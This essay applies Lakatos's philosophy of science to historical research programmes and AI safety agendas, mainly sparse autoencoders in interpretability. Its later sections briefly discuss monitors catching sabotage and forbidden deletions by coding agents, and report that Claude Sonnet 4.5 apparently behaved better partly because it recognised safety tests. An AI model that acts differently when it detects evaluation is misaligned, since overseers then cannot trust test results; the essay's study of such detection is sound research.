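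Astronomers kept working on the theory because it explained other observations, such as why some planets seem to move backwards for part of the year. Johannes Kepler improved it by replacing the circular orbits with ellipses, and Newton's laws then explained the ellipses. In 1729 James Bradley, who had looked for parallax without finding it, announced a different yearly shift in the stars, caused by the Earth moving while their light arrives. Perryman (2012), in *The History of Astrometry*, calls this the first direct proof that the Earth moves through space. It came 109 years before anyone measured a reliable parallax, so astronomers had to take the Earth's motion on trust for much less than "nearly three centuries".

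The search for parallax also produced many false successes. Even the nearest stars have a parallax of only about one second of arc, and Brahe's instruments were about twenty times too coarse to show it. In 1674 Robert Hooke claimed to have found a parallax of about thirty seconds. At least six more astronomers made false claims in the early nineteenth century, until their colleagues came to distrust anyone who announced a parallax.

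Friedrich Bessel had worked on the star 61 Cygni as early as 1812 but needed a better telescope. When he got one, he measured its parallax at 0.314 arcseconds, and the modern figure is 0.286. His rival Wilhelm Struve had already published a tentative 0.125 for the star Vega, close to the true 0.130. Reid and Menten (2020), in *The First Stellar Parallaxes Revisited*, reanalysed Struve's data and found that he had been lucky. He had combined two sets of measurements, one of which gives 0.252 and the other an impossible −0.225. With more data, he dropped the second set and published 0.261, twice the true value. Although the theory he was testing was correct, discarding the data that didn't fit made his estimate worse.

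### Whole-number atomic weights

In 1815 the English physician William Prout proposed, anonymously, that every atom's weight is a whole-number multiple of hydrogen's. His evidence was thin. *Prout's hypothesis* (Giunta, 2003) lists the gas densities Prout quoted from other scientists. With hydrogen as 1, they give about 13.3 for nitrogen, 15.1 for oxygen and 34.0 for chlorine. Prout's adjusted densities give exactly 14, 16 and 36.

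Chlorine was the biggest problem for the law. Better measurements put its atomic weight near 35.5, halfway between two whole numbers. Supporters blamed the size of the unit. In the early 1840s the Swiss chemist Jean de Marignac suggested halving it, and in 1857 Jean-Baptiste Dumas allowed quarters as well. With quarters, no weight can be more than an eighth of the original unit from a permitted value, so only very precise measurements could contradict the law.

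The Belgian chemist Jean Stas made such measurements, and he admits in *Researches on the Mutual Relations of Atomic Weights* that he began with "an almost absolute confidence" in Prout's law. He found that a single kind of experiment could be badly misleading. Lead fitted the law when he compared it with carbon, but not when he compared it with nitrogen or sulphur. He therefore measured each element in several ways, and in 1860 he concluded that the law was a "pure illusion", even if Dumas's fractions were allowed.

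The false assumption, which hardly anybody had questioned, was that all the atoms in a pure sample of an element weigh the same. In 1913 Frederick Soddy proposed the idea of isotopes, atoms of one element that differ in weight, to explain some puzzles about radioactive elements. In 1919 Francis Aston built a machine that sorted atoms by weight, and found that chlorine is a mixture of atoms weighing 35 and 37. It has about three of the lighter atoms for each heavier one, which gives the average of 35.5.

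Aston found that nearly every atom he weighed had a whole-number weight, on a scale that sets oxygen at 16. The exception was hydrogen, which Prout had used as his unit and which weighed 1.008. Stas's figures for nitrogen and ammonium had already suggested in 1860 that the accepted weight of hydrogen was wrong by about one part in 200.

Lakatos cites Prout's theory as one that came back after scientists had refuted it. He also describes Prout's programme as a plan to overthrow the analytical chemistry of its time. That is partly fair, because the chemists' purification methods could not separate isotopes, but the programme itself didn't discover this flaw. *Making isotopes matter* (Hughes, 2009) shows that Aston built his machine to find out whether neon was a mixture, and that the results for other elements astonished him. In a 1922 book, Aston then wrote a history of isotopes that began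 with Prout.

Prout's law was largely right, but someone who had paid chemists in 1860 to keep defending it would probably have got nothing for their money, because no chemist of the time could weigh atoms separately.

### Relativity and Kaufmann's electrons

Special relativity recovered much faster. Physicists already knew that an electron becomes harder to deflect as it approaches the speed of light, but they disagreed about how much harder. Einstein and Hendrik Lorentz had the same formula, which multiplies the electron's resistance to sideways deflection by 1/√(1 − v²/c²), where v is the electron's speed and c is the speed of light. Max Abraham, who treated the electron as a rigid sphere, had a different formula. The two predictions differ by only about 3% at half the speed of light. At nine-tenths of it, Einstein's factor is about 2.3 and Abraham's about 1.8, so a good test needed very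 fast electrons.

Walter Kaufmann sent electrons from radium through electric and magnetic fields and recorded where they landed on a photographic plate. In 1906 he announced that his results ruled out Lorentz and Einstein's formula for how an electron's mass increases with speed. Lorentz was close to giving up. Einstein conceded that Kaufmann's data fitted the rival theories better, but he thought those theories were improbable because they dealt with little besides the electron, while his own covered a much wider range of physics.

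Max Planck reanalysed the data, found that no theory fitted them well, and suspected that gas left inside the apparatus had disturbed the electric field. This was a more useful response because other physicists could check it by building better equipment. Alfred Bucherer's 1908 experiment favoured Einstein, and by about 1915 more careful measurements had convinced most physicists. In 1938 two American physicists argued that experiments like Bucherer's had been too crude to decide the question, so the evidence that helped relativity recover from an inadequate test may have been inadequate too.

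Unlike Copernicus and Prout, Einstein did not have to give anything up. He also needed very little support, since he was working in a patent office when he published the theory.

### Continental drift

In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and had since drifted apart. He pointed to coastlines that fit together, to matching fossils and rocks on opposite sides of the Atlantic, and to traces of ancient glaciers in places that are now hot.

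Wegener's theory failed to explain what could move a continent. He suggested tidal forces and a force that pushes land towards the equator. The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated that both were far too weak, and that the rock beneath the continents was too stiff for them to plough through it. Wegener also thought that surveys had shown Greenland drifting by more than 30 metres a year. The Atlantic actually widens by a few centimetres a year, so the drift in those surveys came from errors in measuring longitude and, like Hooke's parallax, was false evidence for a correct theory.

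Wegener's defenders argued that geologists did not yet know all the forces that could move continents. Around 1930 Arthur Holmes suggested that heat inside the Earth makes solid rock flow very slowly and carry the continents. He was roughly correct, but nobody could observe the flow. The South African geologist Alexander du Toit went on collecting matching rocks, while most geologists in the United States dismissed continental drift.

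Geologists changed their minds about continental drift because of magnetic evidence. Many rocks preserve the direction of the Earth's magnetic field from when they formed, and in the 1950s physicists found that the records from Europe and North America matched only if the two continents had moved. In 1963 Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews reasoned that if new sea floor forms at mid-ocean ridges and spreads outwards, it should carry matching magnetic stripes on either side of the ridge. By 1966 ship surveys had found the stripes in convincing detail, and within a few years most geologists had accepted drift.

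This showed that Wegener was right that the continents had moved but wrong about how. They travel as part of large plates that also include sea floor, so they do not plough through it.

### Neural networks after "Perceptrons"

In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, an early neural network that learned from examples. It multiplied each input by a weight, added up the results and answered yes if the total exceeded a threshold. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in their book *Perceptrons* that there are simple things such a machine cannot do. The smallest example is to answer yes when exactly one of two inputs is on. With weights w₁ and w₂ and a threshold t, the machine would need all of the following:

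- Neither input on, answer no: 0 ≤ t
- Only the first on, answer yes: w₁ > t
- Only the second on, answer yes: w₂ > t
- Both on, answer no: w₁ + w₂ ≤ t

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t is at least as large as t, which contradicts the last condition. So no choice of weights will work, however long the machine trains.

Adding a second layer lets a network detect when exactly one of two inputs is on. One unit detects whether at least one input is on, another detects whether both are, and the output is yes if the first unit fires and the second doesn't. Minsky and Papert knew that extra layers helped, but nobody had a good way to train them, and they guessed that work on multilayer networks would lead nowhere. Their proof showed exactly which assumption was wrong (that one layer is enough), which a failed experiment rarely does. Many people still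 took it as a verdict on all neural networks, and funding for them became scarce. Historians disagree about how much of this was due to the book, since interest had already been fading.

A few researchers carried on. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that backpropagation could train the middle layers, by working backwards from an error to find how much each weight had contributed to it. Others had worked out versions of the method in the 1970s, when few people were paying attention. The networks later went out of fashion again until 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered one in a contest to label photographs. They had trained it on over a million labelled photographs, using two graphics cards made for video games. The correct label was missing from its five best guesses 15% of the time, against 26% for the best competitor. The networks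 had needed data and computing power, as well as a training method, to succeed.

The surviving claim was that networks of simple units can learn difficult tasks if they have enough layers. Minsky and Papert's theorems are still true.

### Vortex atoms and cold fusion

In 1867 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, suggested that atoms are whirling rings in the ether, a fluid that physicists then thought filled all space. Hermann von Helmholtz had proved that a vortex in a perfect fluid can never break up, which would explain why atoms last for ever. Rings can also form different knots, which might explain why there are different elements, and can vibrate, which might explain why each element gives off light of particular colours.

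Kelvin's vortex theory of the atom was a beautiful idea, but it never produced a correct number. Nobody could calculate the colours of a real element's light from a knotted ring, or show that the more complicated rings would be stable. Heat was another difficulty, because a vortex ring slows down as it gains energy, while the atoms of a heated gas speed up. Supporters mostly blamed the extremely hard mathematics and hoped it would improve. It did, but that didn't solve the theory's physical problems. Kelvin had lost faith in the theory by about 1890. Meanwhile, his friend Peter Guthrie Tait had started to classify knots to find out how many elements there could be, and his tables helped to found the mathematical theory of knots.

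Cold fusion was respectable for a much shorter time. In March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at the University of Utah that passing a current through heavy water, which contains deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, had produced more heat than any chemical reaction could explain. They believed deuterium nuclei were fusing inside their palladium electrode.

When two deuterium nuclei fuse in the ordinary way, they release about 3.7 million electronvolts of energy on average, and about half the time they also release a neutron. One watt of heat should therefore come with nearly a trillion neutrons a second, enough to endanger anyone in the room. Fleischmann and Pons reported a tiny fraction of that number, and physicists soon questioned even that measurement. Several leading laboratories tried to repeat the experiment and found neither the neutrons nor the heat.

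Defenders of cold fusion blamed failed replications on bad batches of palladium, electrodes that had not absorbed enough deuterium, and the assumption that fusion has to produce neutrons. The complaint about absorption was reasonable, because high levels are hard to reach and a test without them might miss a real effect. But a Google-funded team worked on this problem for several years and reported in 2019 that it had found no evidence of cold fusion. Small groups continue the work, but 37 years after the announcement nobody has an experiment that other laboratories can reliably repeat.

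| Programme | Failed test | Assumption that defenders blamed | What kept the work alive | Time to recovery | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving Earth (1543) | No yearly shift in the stars | The stars are fairly near | Success with the planets, then Newton's physics | 186 years to Bradley, 295 to Bessel | The Earth's motion, but not the circular orbits |
| Whole-number atomic weights (1815) | Chlorine weighs about 35.5 | The unit is a whole hydrogen atom | Many other weights close to whole numbers | 104 years | Whole numbers for single isotopes, with hydrogen as the exception |
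| Special relativity (1905) | Kaufmann's fast electrons | Kaufmann's apparatus was adequate | The theory's wide range | 3 to 10 years | All of it |
| Continental drift (1912) | No force strong enough to move continents | Geologists knew all the forces | Matching rocks and fossils | About 55 years | The movement, but not the mechanism |
| Neural networks (1958) | Proofs about single-layer networks (1969) | One layer is enough | A few committed researchers | 17 years from the proofs to backpropagation, 43 to the photograph contest | Learning in networks with many layers |
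| Vortex atoms (1867) | No correct spectrum and no proof of stability | The mathematics was good enough | Elegance and interesting mathematics | Never | The theory of knots |
| Cold fusion (1989) | No neutrons and no repeatable heat | The electrodes were adequate, and fusion must produce neutrons | The size of the prize | None in 37 years | No confirmed effect |

### What people could have seen at the time

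The recoveries look inevitable now, partly because of how people wrote them up. In a letter quoted by Hughes, Soddy complained that people easily suppose that "things which look obvious after a discovery were just as obvious before". It is fairer to ask what a sensible funder could have noticed shortly after each failure.

Partial success on some other problem is the most promising sign. Copernicus's theory made sense of the planets, relativity explained why experiments had failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, and Wegener could account for fossils and glaciers that puzzled everyone else. Prout's law had a similar success. In 1901 the physicist Robert Strutt calculated that there was at most about one chance in a thousand that atomic weights would lie so close to whole numbers by accident. Stas had shown that the law was false as stated, but the pattern still needed an explanation.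 Vortex atoms had no comparable success, because they explained only general features that Kelvin had designed them to explain. The only success claimed for cold fusion was heat that other people couldn't reproduce.

Neural networks in 1969 had shown much weaker signs of promise. Rosenblatt's machines had learned a few simple tasks, but programs that manipulated symbols and rules were doing more impressive things.

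Instrument limits are not a very reliable guide to which programmes deserve protection, because defenders of every programme could point to some. It matters more whether anyone could say how good an instrument would have to be to detect the predicted effect. Nobody could say this about parallax before 1838 because, as Perryman notes, the distances of even the nearest stars were unknown. Copernicus's excuse could therefore have lasted for ever. It happened to be true, but a funder would have been right not to give it much weight on its own. Planck's doubts about Kaufmann's vacuum were a much better excuse, because someone could build a better vacuum.

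Niels Bohr did better still in 1913, when he turned an apparent refutation of his theory of the atom into one of its successes. Alfred Fowler had found spectral lines in a tube of hydrogen and helium. He thought they came from hydrogen, but Bohr's theory did not allow hydrogen to produce those lines. As Lakatos tells it, Bohr did not question the observations. He said that the lines came from helium, and correctly predicted that they would appear in a tube of helium and chlorine with no hydrogen added.

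Independent kinds of evidence eventually settled most of these cases. Neither Bradley's shift nor the magnetic stripes relied on the evidence already in dispute, which was the distance of the stars in one case and the interpretation of fossils in the other. The evidence for cold fusion, by contrast, came mostly from variations on the same experiment. Independent support tends to arrive late, however. Wegener's theory was fourteen years old when American geologists met in New York in 1926 and mostly attacked it, and the magnetic evidence was still decades away.

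The five conditions for protection (a stated core, a plan for revision, a feasible next test, a large gain and few better rivals) would have produced a mixed record. They would have favoured relativity after Kaufmann's results. They would have counted against vortex atoms after the first decade or so, since nobody could do the calculations that a test required. The lack of a feasible test would also have counted against Prout's law in 1860, although the law was mostly right. In April 1989 the conditions would have favoured cold fusion, which offered an enormous gain and was quick to test. A few months of work in good laboratories was worth doing to find out, but continuing for years after the results came in was a mistake.

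### How many people it took

Keeping an idea alive usually took few resources. Graney reports that historians can identify only about fifteen Copernicans in Brahe's time. Relativity needed a handful of theorists, a few scattered geologists kept continental drift alive, and the neural network researchers of the 1970s would have fitted into a lecture room. Most of the work on vortex atoms required only paper, so nobody lost much when the theory failed.

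The evidence that settled the matter was often expensive to get, and most of the money came from people with other aims. The Danish crown paid for Brahe's observatory, at a cost comparable to NASA's budget as a share of its means. Brahe rejected Copernicus's theory, but Kepler used Brahe's observations to work out the elliptical orbits that made it accurate. Navies paid for much of the mapping of the ocean floor because they were interested in submarines. The 2012 network relied on photographs from a project for which tens of thousands of online workers had labelled images, and on graphics cards whose development was funded by the video game market.

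Hundreds of laboratories tried cold fusion within weeks of its announcement, because the equipment was simple and the possible reward was immense. With so many attempts, researchers reached a negative verdict sooner, and only a small group carried on afterwards.

An AI safety funder could conclude from these cases that supporting two or three people for several years may be enough to keep a doubtful agenda going, and that paying for a good measurement may help it more than hiring ten more people to defend it. The cases support this only loosely. For instance, an agenda that can't be tried without training a very large model would be expensive to continue.

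### Why the survivors give no success rate

A list of five recoveries and two failures doesn't show how often programmes recover, because whoever compiled it chose the cases. Textbooks describe Copernicus and Wegener because they were right, and hardly anyone writes about a theory that failed a test in 1880 and disappeared. The failures people do remember are famous for other reasons, vortex atoms because of Kelvin and the knot theory they inspired, and cold fusion because of its press conference.

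If historians remember every programme that recovered but only one in fifty of those that didn't, the five recoveries and two failures on the list represent 5 recoveries and 100 failures, a recovery rate of just under 5%. If they remember half of the failures, the rate is 5 out of 9. The list would be the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell which rate is right. It also leaves out programmes whose fate is undecided, such as the research at the centre of the dispute over IQ.

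Persistence in the face of hostile experts is no evidence that an agenda will recover. The Copernicans, Wegener and the neural network researchers all persisted while most experts disagreed with them, but so did Fleischmann and Pons, whose programme failed. Features that the survivors had and the failures lacked, such as partial success on other problems, are more informative, but seven hand-picked cases are too few to show that the difference is real.

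No systematic study seems to have followed research programmes from their first failed test and counted how many recovered. The closest evidence is research on "sleeping beauties", papers that go uncited for years or decades and then suddenly attract citations. Citation researchers have found many of them. But a paper can be ignored without having failed any test, and an old idea can attract citations again without being true, so these studies can't be used to estimate how often programmes recover from early failure.

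Somebody could start collecting the figures for AI safety now. They would have to list each agenda when it begins, record its first clear negative result, and check a few years later what had become of it, even if nobody talks about it any more. The early editions of Arb Research's annual review would be a reasonable place to start.

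## Telling protection from dogmatism

From the outside, a team that is protecting a sound idea looks much like a team that is clinging to a dead one. Each can explain its last failure, and each has another experiment in mind. A reviewer won't learn much by asking whether the team is sincere, because dogmatic people usually are. It is more useful to ask what the team changed after the failure and what came of the change:

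1. Does the revision predict anything that the earlier version did not?
2. Has any such prediction come true?
3. Can other people test the revision without relying on the failure it explains?
4. Does the revision follow the plan that the team had before the failure?
5. Is the team still working on the problem it set out to solve?
6. Has the team recorded its failures where other people can see them?

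An agenda doesn't need six good answers at once. For instance, a revision the team made last month can't have a confirmed prediction yet. A reviewer should worry more when an agenda gets the same bad answer at every review.

### Three kinds of ad hoc revision

An excuse that adds nothing testable is the most obvious kind of ad hoc revision, but in *Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, Lakatos also called some revisions ad hoc that do add something testable. The invented agenda in which a coding agent forecasts its own actions can illustrate each kind. The agent's forecasts caught 55% of the forbidden deletions, and a simple filter caught 80%.

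Suppose the team claims that the agent can forecast its actions only when it is attentive, and that it was inattentive in the cases it missed. If the only sign of inattention is a deletion the agent failed to forecast, the new claim predicts nothing that the old one didn't. Lakatos gives the verbal evasions of pseudoscience as examples of this.

Now suppose the team blames the agent's small size and predicts that a larger one will do better, but it doesn't. The revision made a new prediction and was worth trying, but the prediction failed. Lakatos put an idea from physics in this category. After experiments failed to detect the earth's motion through the ether, Hendrik Lorentz and George FitzGerald proposed that moving objects shrink slightly in their direction of travel.

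Finally, suppose the team adds the filter's list of deletion commands to its system, predicts that the combination will catch 85% of deletions, and is right. The prediction is new and true, but it doesn't support the idea that agents can forecast their own actions, because the success came from the filter. Lakatos calls a successful patch like this ad hoc if it is not part of the programme's plan. He thought this explained why Max Planck disliked his own 1900 formula for heat radiation, which Planck regarded as arbitrary.

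Engineers in AI research can usually raise a score by adding something to the system, so a reviewer can easily miss that a patch, rather than the central idea, produced the gain. To check, the reviewer can ask the team to rerun the system without the central idea. If the score barely falls, the idea deserves little credit for the result.

Philosophers still disagree about what "ad hoc" means. John Worrall calls even the successful proposal of Neptune "certainly ad hoc" in one straightforward sense, so inventing a hypothesis to deal with a failure can't be a fault in itself. *Moving Too Fast* proposes that a hypothesis is ad hoc when contrary evidence leads scientists to accept it even though the theory's core, the auxiliary assumptions and the evidence together do not entail it. On this definition, a team could reasonably treat "the agent was too small" as a guess to investigate, but not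 as an established explanation. *Magic of Ad Hoc Solutions* rejects Lakatos's view that the term has several senses. A reviewer doesn't have to settle this, because they can answer the questions about new content, confirmation and the plan separately.

### Zahar's amendment on new facts

Lakatos at first gave credit only for facts that nobody had expected. By that standard, Einstein's theory got no credit for explaining Mercury's orbit, which had puzzled astronomers for decades. In 1973 Elie Zahar proposed an amendment, which Lakatos later accepted. A known fact can count as new for a theory if no rival predicts it and nobody designed the theory's core to explain it. In *On Novel Facts*, Carrier quotes Worrall's summary, "one can't use the same fact twice", meaning once to build a theory and again to support it.

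Machine-learning researchers follow a similar rule when they keep test data separate from training data. Suppose a team notices that its monitor misses sabotage in Python programs, and adds a component to catch it. The monitor now catches those cases, but they can't count as evidence for the component, because the team used them to design it. If the component also catches sabotage in a language the team never examined, that does count, even if the test cases are ten years old.

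The philosopher Alan Musgrave objected that Zahar's rule makes the evidence for a theory depend on its author's biography, so two scientists could arrive at the same theory and deserve different amounts of credit. Carrier adds that historians often can't reconstruct the biography. They have at least six accounts of what led Antoine Lavoisier to his oxygen theory of burning. Under Zahar's rule, the gas released when chemists recover a metal from its oxide can support his theory if he started from the weight that metals gain when they burn, but not if he started from the fizzing of substances that release air.

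Michael Gardner suggested asking only whether the scientist knew the fact beforehand. Carrier replies that this would reward ignorance, since the less a scientist knew, the more impressive the theory would be. Carrier's own rule doesn't depend on the scientist. It accepts a revision that explains the troublesome fact and at least one other independent fact that the rival theory either gets wrong or doesn't cover.

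Musgrave's objection is less serious for a working AI safety team than for Lavoisier, because the team can keep dated records of which results it had seen when it changed its method. But the records won't show what its members had heard from colleagues, so a reviewer can also apply Carrier's rule and ask for one success that the team didn't design the revision to produce and that a simpler method doesn't also achieve.

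### Lakatos's demand for a public record

Lakatos thought it was rational to stay with a degenerating programme even after a rival had overtaken it, as long as people did not deny its poor record or deceive themselves about the risk. He wanted the scores of both sides "recorded and publicly displayed at all times".

A public record matters because without one, a team can produce confirmed predictions by trying often enough. Suppose a useless method has a 5% chance of a lucky win on any one task. If the team tries it on 20 independent tasks, the chance of at least one win is about 64%. A reader who sees only the win will think a risky prediction came true.

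Lakatos recommended that journals reject most papers from degenerating programmes and that research foundations refuse to fund such programmes. He expected the papers to repeat old positions or explain away contrary evidence by rewording their claims. But journals that reject everything from a struggling programme make its failures harder to find. They would serve his purpose better by rejecting the excuses and publishing careful negative results.

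### How sparse autoencoders won support

Sparse autoencoders are a good case for these questions because their supporters made real discoveries before the disappointing tests began. The method grew out of the superposition hypothesis, which was meant to explain why a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, proposed that a network can store more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap. The overlap causes little confusion as long as few concepts are active at once.

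"Toy Models of Superposition" tested the idea on tiny networks that had to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When every feature was always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network stored all five, with their directions arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

If language models do the same, an activation vector x should be roughly the sum of a few directions from a long list. A basic sparse autoencoder tries to recover the list in these steps:

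- **f = ReLU(Wx + b)** computes the latents f. ReLU replaces negative values with zero.
- **x̂ = Df + c** rebuilds the activations. Each column of D is the direction belonging to one latent.
- **loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ** is the quantity that training reduces. The squared term penalises poor reconstruction, and the sum penalises using many latents at once. The number λ sets the balance between them, assuming that the columns of D have a fixed length.

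A sparse autoencoder's loss rewards sparse, accurate reconstructions, not latents that match concepts the model actually uses. Researchers hoped that training on this loss would produce such latents anyway, but that is an auxiliary hypothesis.

The early results were encouraging. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken and colleagues (2023) extracted more than 4,000 features from a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. These included features for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. The Hebrew feature did not show up in the examples that most strongly activated any single neuron. The superposition hypothesis implies that such hidden features should exist, so this was a new fact of the kind Lakatos wanted.

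Templeton and colleagues (2024) showed in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that the method could work beyond toy models. They trained autoencoders with up to 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, which was then a commercial model. One latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and pictures. When the researchers set its activation to ten times its usual maximum, the model generated text identifying itself as the bridge. In a progress update from around that time, Google DeepMind's interpretability team named scaling up autoencoders and studying their basic science as its two main goals.

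A reviewer in mid-2024 could have given good answers to most of the six questions, but there were some warning signs. About 65% of the latents in the largest Claude autoencoder never became active. OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4, and when GPT-4 ran on the rebuilt activations, it performed like a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power. Researchers had also rarely compared autoencoders with strong, simple methods on tasks that people outside interpretability cared about.

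### Tests against simpler methods

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) made such a comparison in *AxBench*, using two sizes of the Gemma 2 model. One task was to detect whether a concept was present in a text. The other was steering, which means getting a model to write about a chosen concept, for example by changing its activations, while it still follows instructions and writes fluently. Autoencoders did badly at both. For steering, asking for the concept in the prompt worked best. For detection, one of the best methods was to subtract the average activation on text without the concept from the average activation on text with it.

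Kantamneni and colleagues predicted that an autoencoder's dictionary of recognisable concepts would help classifiers most in hard conditions: few labelled examples, very uneven classes, wrong labels, or test data unlike the training data. Autoencoder probes won on some of the 113 datasets they used, but with so many datasets a few wins mean little. The team therefore tested whether adding these probes to a researcher's toolkit improved the results overall. They found no way of combining autoencoders with ordinary methods that consistently beat combinations of ordinary methods alone.

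*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* says it was discouraging to watch early gains vanish against simple baselines "because we really wanted SAEs to win!", so hostility to SAEs is unlikely to explain the result.

In 2026 Korznikov and colleagues tested autoencoders on real language models as well as on artificial data. They built some autoencoders with either the directions or the activation patterns fixed at random values, and these did almost as well as fully trained ones.

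| Measure | Sparse autoencoder | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Steering in *AxBench*, from 0 to 2 | about 0.17 | about 0.89 (asking in the prompt) |
| Detection in *AxBench*, where 0.5 is chance | about 0.70 | about 0.94 (difference of averages) |
| Interpretability score | 0.90 | 0.87 (random version) |
| Classification from a few latents | 0.72 | 0.69 (random version) |
| Editing the model's behaviour | 0.72 | 0.73 (random version) |

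The comparison with random versions also weakens some of the earlier successes. If an autoencoder with random directions can score 0.87 for interpretability, a high score is poor evidence that the method has found the model's own concepts. Some predictions that seemed to come true in 2023 and 2024 may have been easier to satisfy than people realised.

### The defences

Supporters of sparse autoencoders fairly objected that in *AxBench* the rival detector learned from labelled examples, whereas the researchers chose each latent by its automatically written description. When the researchers used the labelled examples to choose latents, the detection score rose above 0.9. This did not help with steering, but *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) improved steering two- to threefold by choosing latents for their effect on the model's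 output instead of the text that activates them. That made autoencoders competitive with some methods that use labelled data. The revision made a new prediction that other people could test, and it came true.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, argued that DeepMind's experiment on harmful intent tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, not the main claims about autoencoders. Even a perfect list of the model's concepts, he said, might not produce a classifier that works better on unfamiliar prompts. He therefore read the result as evidence about the limits of interpretability in general, a reading that defends autoencoders but somewhat weakens the case for the wider field.

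A member of DeepMind's team replied that it had other reasons for its decision. Several attempts at other practical tasks had failed, including one at unlearning (removing knowledge from a model). Autoencoders had also proved to have many defects, and their few practical successes seemed niche or contrived. The team member would have been content with a result slightly worse than the linear probe's, but thought such a large gap meant the autoencoder had failed to find the right concepts.

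Marks's argument would be weak if he hadn't also offered a better test. He considered it fair to let people use their understanding of the latents to decide which ones a classifier may use. His group had tried this on a classifier that guessed people's professions from short biographies and relied partly on gender. They found the latents related to gender and removed their influence, without needing examples that separated gender from profession. Marks then volunteered evidence against his own position, which dogmatic people rarely do. He said that deleting gendered words also works well on this task, which made him less confident that the method would succeed on harder ones.

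Another participant pointed out that an autoencoder's latents contain less information than the original activations, so a linear probe starts with an advantage. The model's concept of harmful intent may also differ slightly from the one in the researchers' labels. If so, the latent should be better at predicting what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse a request, than at matching the labels. This is a good defence because an experiment could show that the latent does no better there either.

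Other supporters started using the method for a different purpose. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue for this change in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. Some of the same researchers had already used autoencoders to suggest hypotheses about large collections of text, such as what makes people click on a headline. On real datasets, their method produced about twice as many statistically significant findings as competing methods and used far less computing.

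That is a real success, but analysing headlines is far from understanding a model well enough to keep it safe. Lakatos worried about this kind of drift, and in a passage that Hartmann quotes, he wrote that researchers may "travel away from the original problem with enormous speed" without noticing. His example was the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lakatos complained that Carnap had set out to show how evidence can support scientific theories and ended up with technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. Lakatos objected when researchers were mainly solving problems that their own methods had created, not when they switched to a more interesting problem.

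Some work on autoencoders fits that description. One well-known defect is absorption. Suppose one latent stands for words that begin with S and another for the word "short". Activating both for "short" would be penalized twice for sparsity, so the autoencoder learns to activate only the "short" latent. The other latent still looks as if it stands for words beginning with S, but it skips some of them. Researchers then designed Matryoshka autoencoders, which nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. These reduced absorption and did better at some classification tasks, though their reconstructions were slightly worse. The revision was not ad hoc, because it also improved classification, but absorption was a problem only because people were using autoencoders.

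The best evidence of progress on the original problem came from a related method. In March 2025, the day after DeepMind's announcement, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They used transcoders, which rebuild the output of part of a model from its input, to trace how features influence one another. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet, a feature for the rhyming word "rabbit" became active before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model ended the line with a different rhyme. Few people had expected a system that produces one word at a time to plan ahead like this. But the researchers got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and a sceptic in the exchange with Marks called the work exciting but saw "a lot of ifs" before it could help with safety.

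### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

In December 2025 the disagreement spread from autoencoders to the purpose of interpretability. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Neel Nanda and others on DeepMind's team gave up the goal of fully working out how a model computes its answers. They proposed starting from a problem that matters for safety, choosing a task that would measure progress on it, and trying the simplest methods first, using an autoencoder only if those failed.

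A few days later Leo Gao of OpenAI replied with *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argued that a complete explanation of a mechanism is more likely to hold in new situations than a method that merely works on today's tests. He also thought ambitious work was making progress. He and his colleagues had trained language models in which nearly all connections were zero, and found that the circuits performing simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models of similar quality.

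Gao's group changed an auxiliary hypothesis, the assumption that researchers must explain whatever network ordinary training produces. The group predicted that this change would lead to simpler circuits and found them, so the revision counts as progressive so far. But the group's models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary ones of the same ability. Unless researchers can connect them to the models that companies use, the original problem will remain unsolved.

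The pragmatic approach gives up the core claim that complete understanding is feasible, so a reviewer should judge it as a new agenda, without credit or blame for the old one's record. DeepMind's team made this easy by announcing the change and giving its reasons. The new agenda should also be open to criticism. A team free to choose any method and task can always report some success, so it should choose the task and the simple method it will compare against before the experiment.

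Autoencoders are still in use. DeepMind released a large set of them for its Gemma 3 models in December 2025, and Anthropic used autoencoders to examine Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. Anthropic's researchers found that, during training, latents connected with fake or suspicious content had become more active on material resembling safety tests. Suppressing some of these latents made the model misbehave somewhat more often, which suggested that it behaved better partly because it recognised tests. This finding is useful for safety, but simpler steering methods gave similar evidence.

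The answers to the six questions differ across parts of the agenda. The superposition hypothesis has lost little support, because hardly any of the failed tests were aimed at it. The claim that current autoencoders recover the model's own concepts is now poorly supported, and the 2026 comparison with random versions is the strongest evidence against it. Autoencoders have had modest success at suggesting what to investigate. In 2026 that record justifies a few small projects on better ways of finding features, and occasional use of autoencoders in audits alongside simpler methods. It does not justify making them the main focus of a large interpretability team again, or relying on them to show that a model has no dangerous concepts.

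### When the questions give the wrong answer

A reviewer can apply these questions carefully and still be wrong. In 1974 Peter Urbach, a student of Lakatos's, used the criteria to compare two research programmes on why groups of people differ in average IQ scores. The environmental programme attributed the differences to circumstances such as schooling, and the hereditarian programme attributed them to genes. Urbach judged that the environmental programme was degenerating compared with its rival. Lakatos had encouraged the work and collaborated on it.

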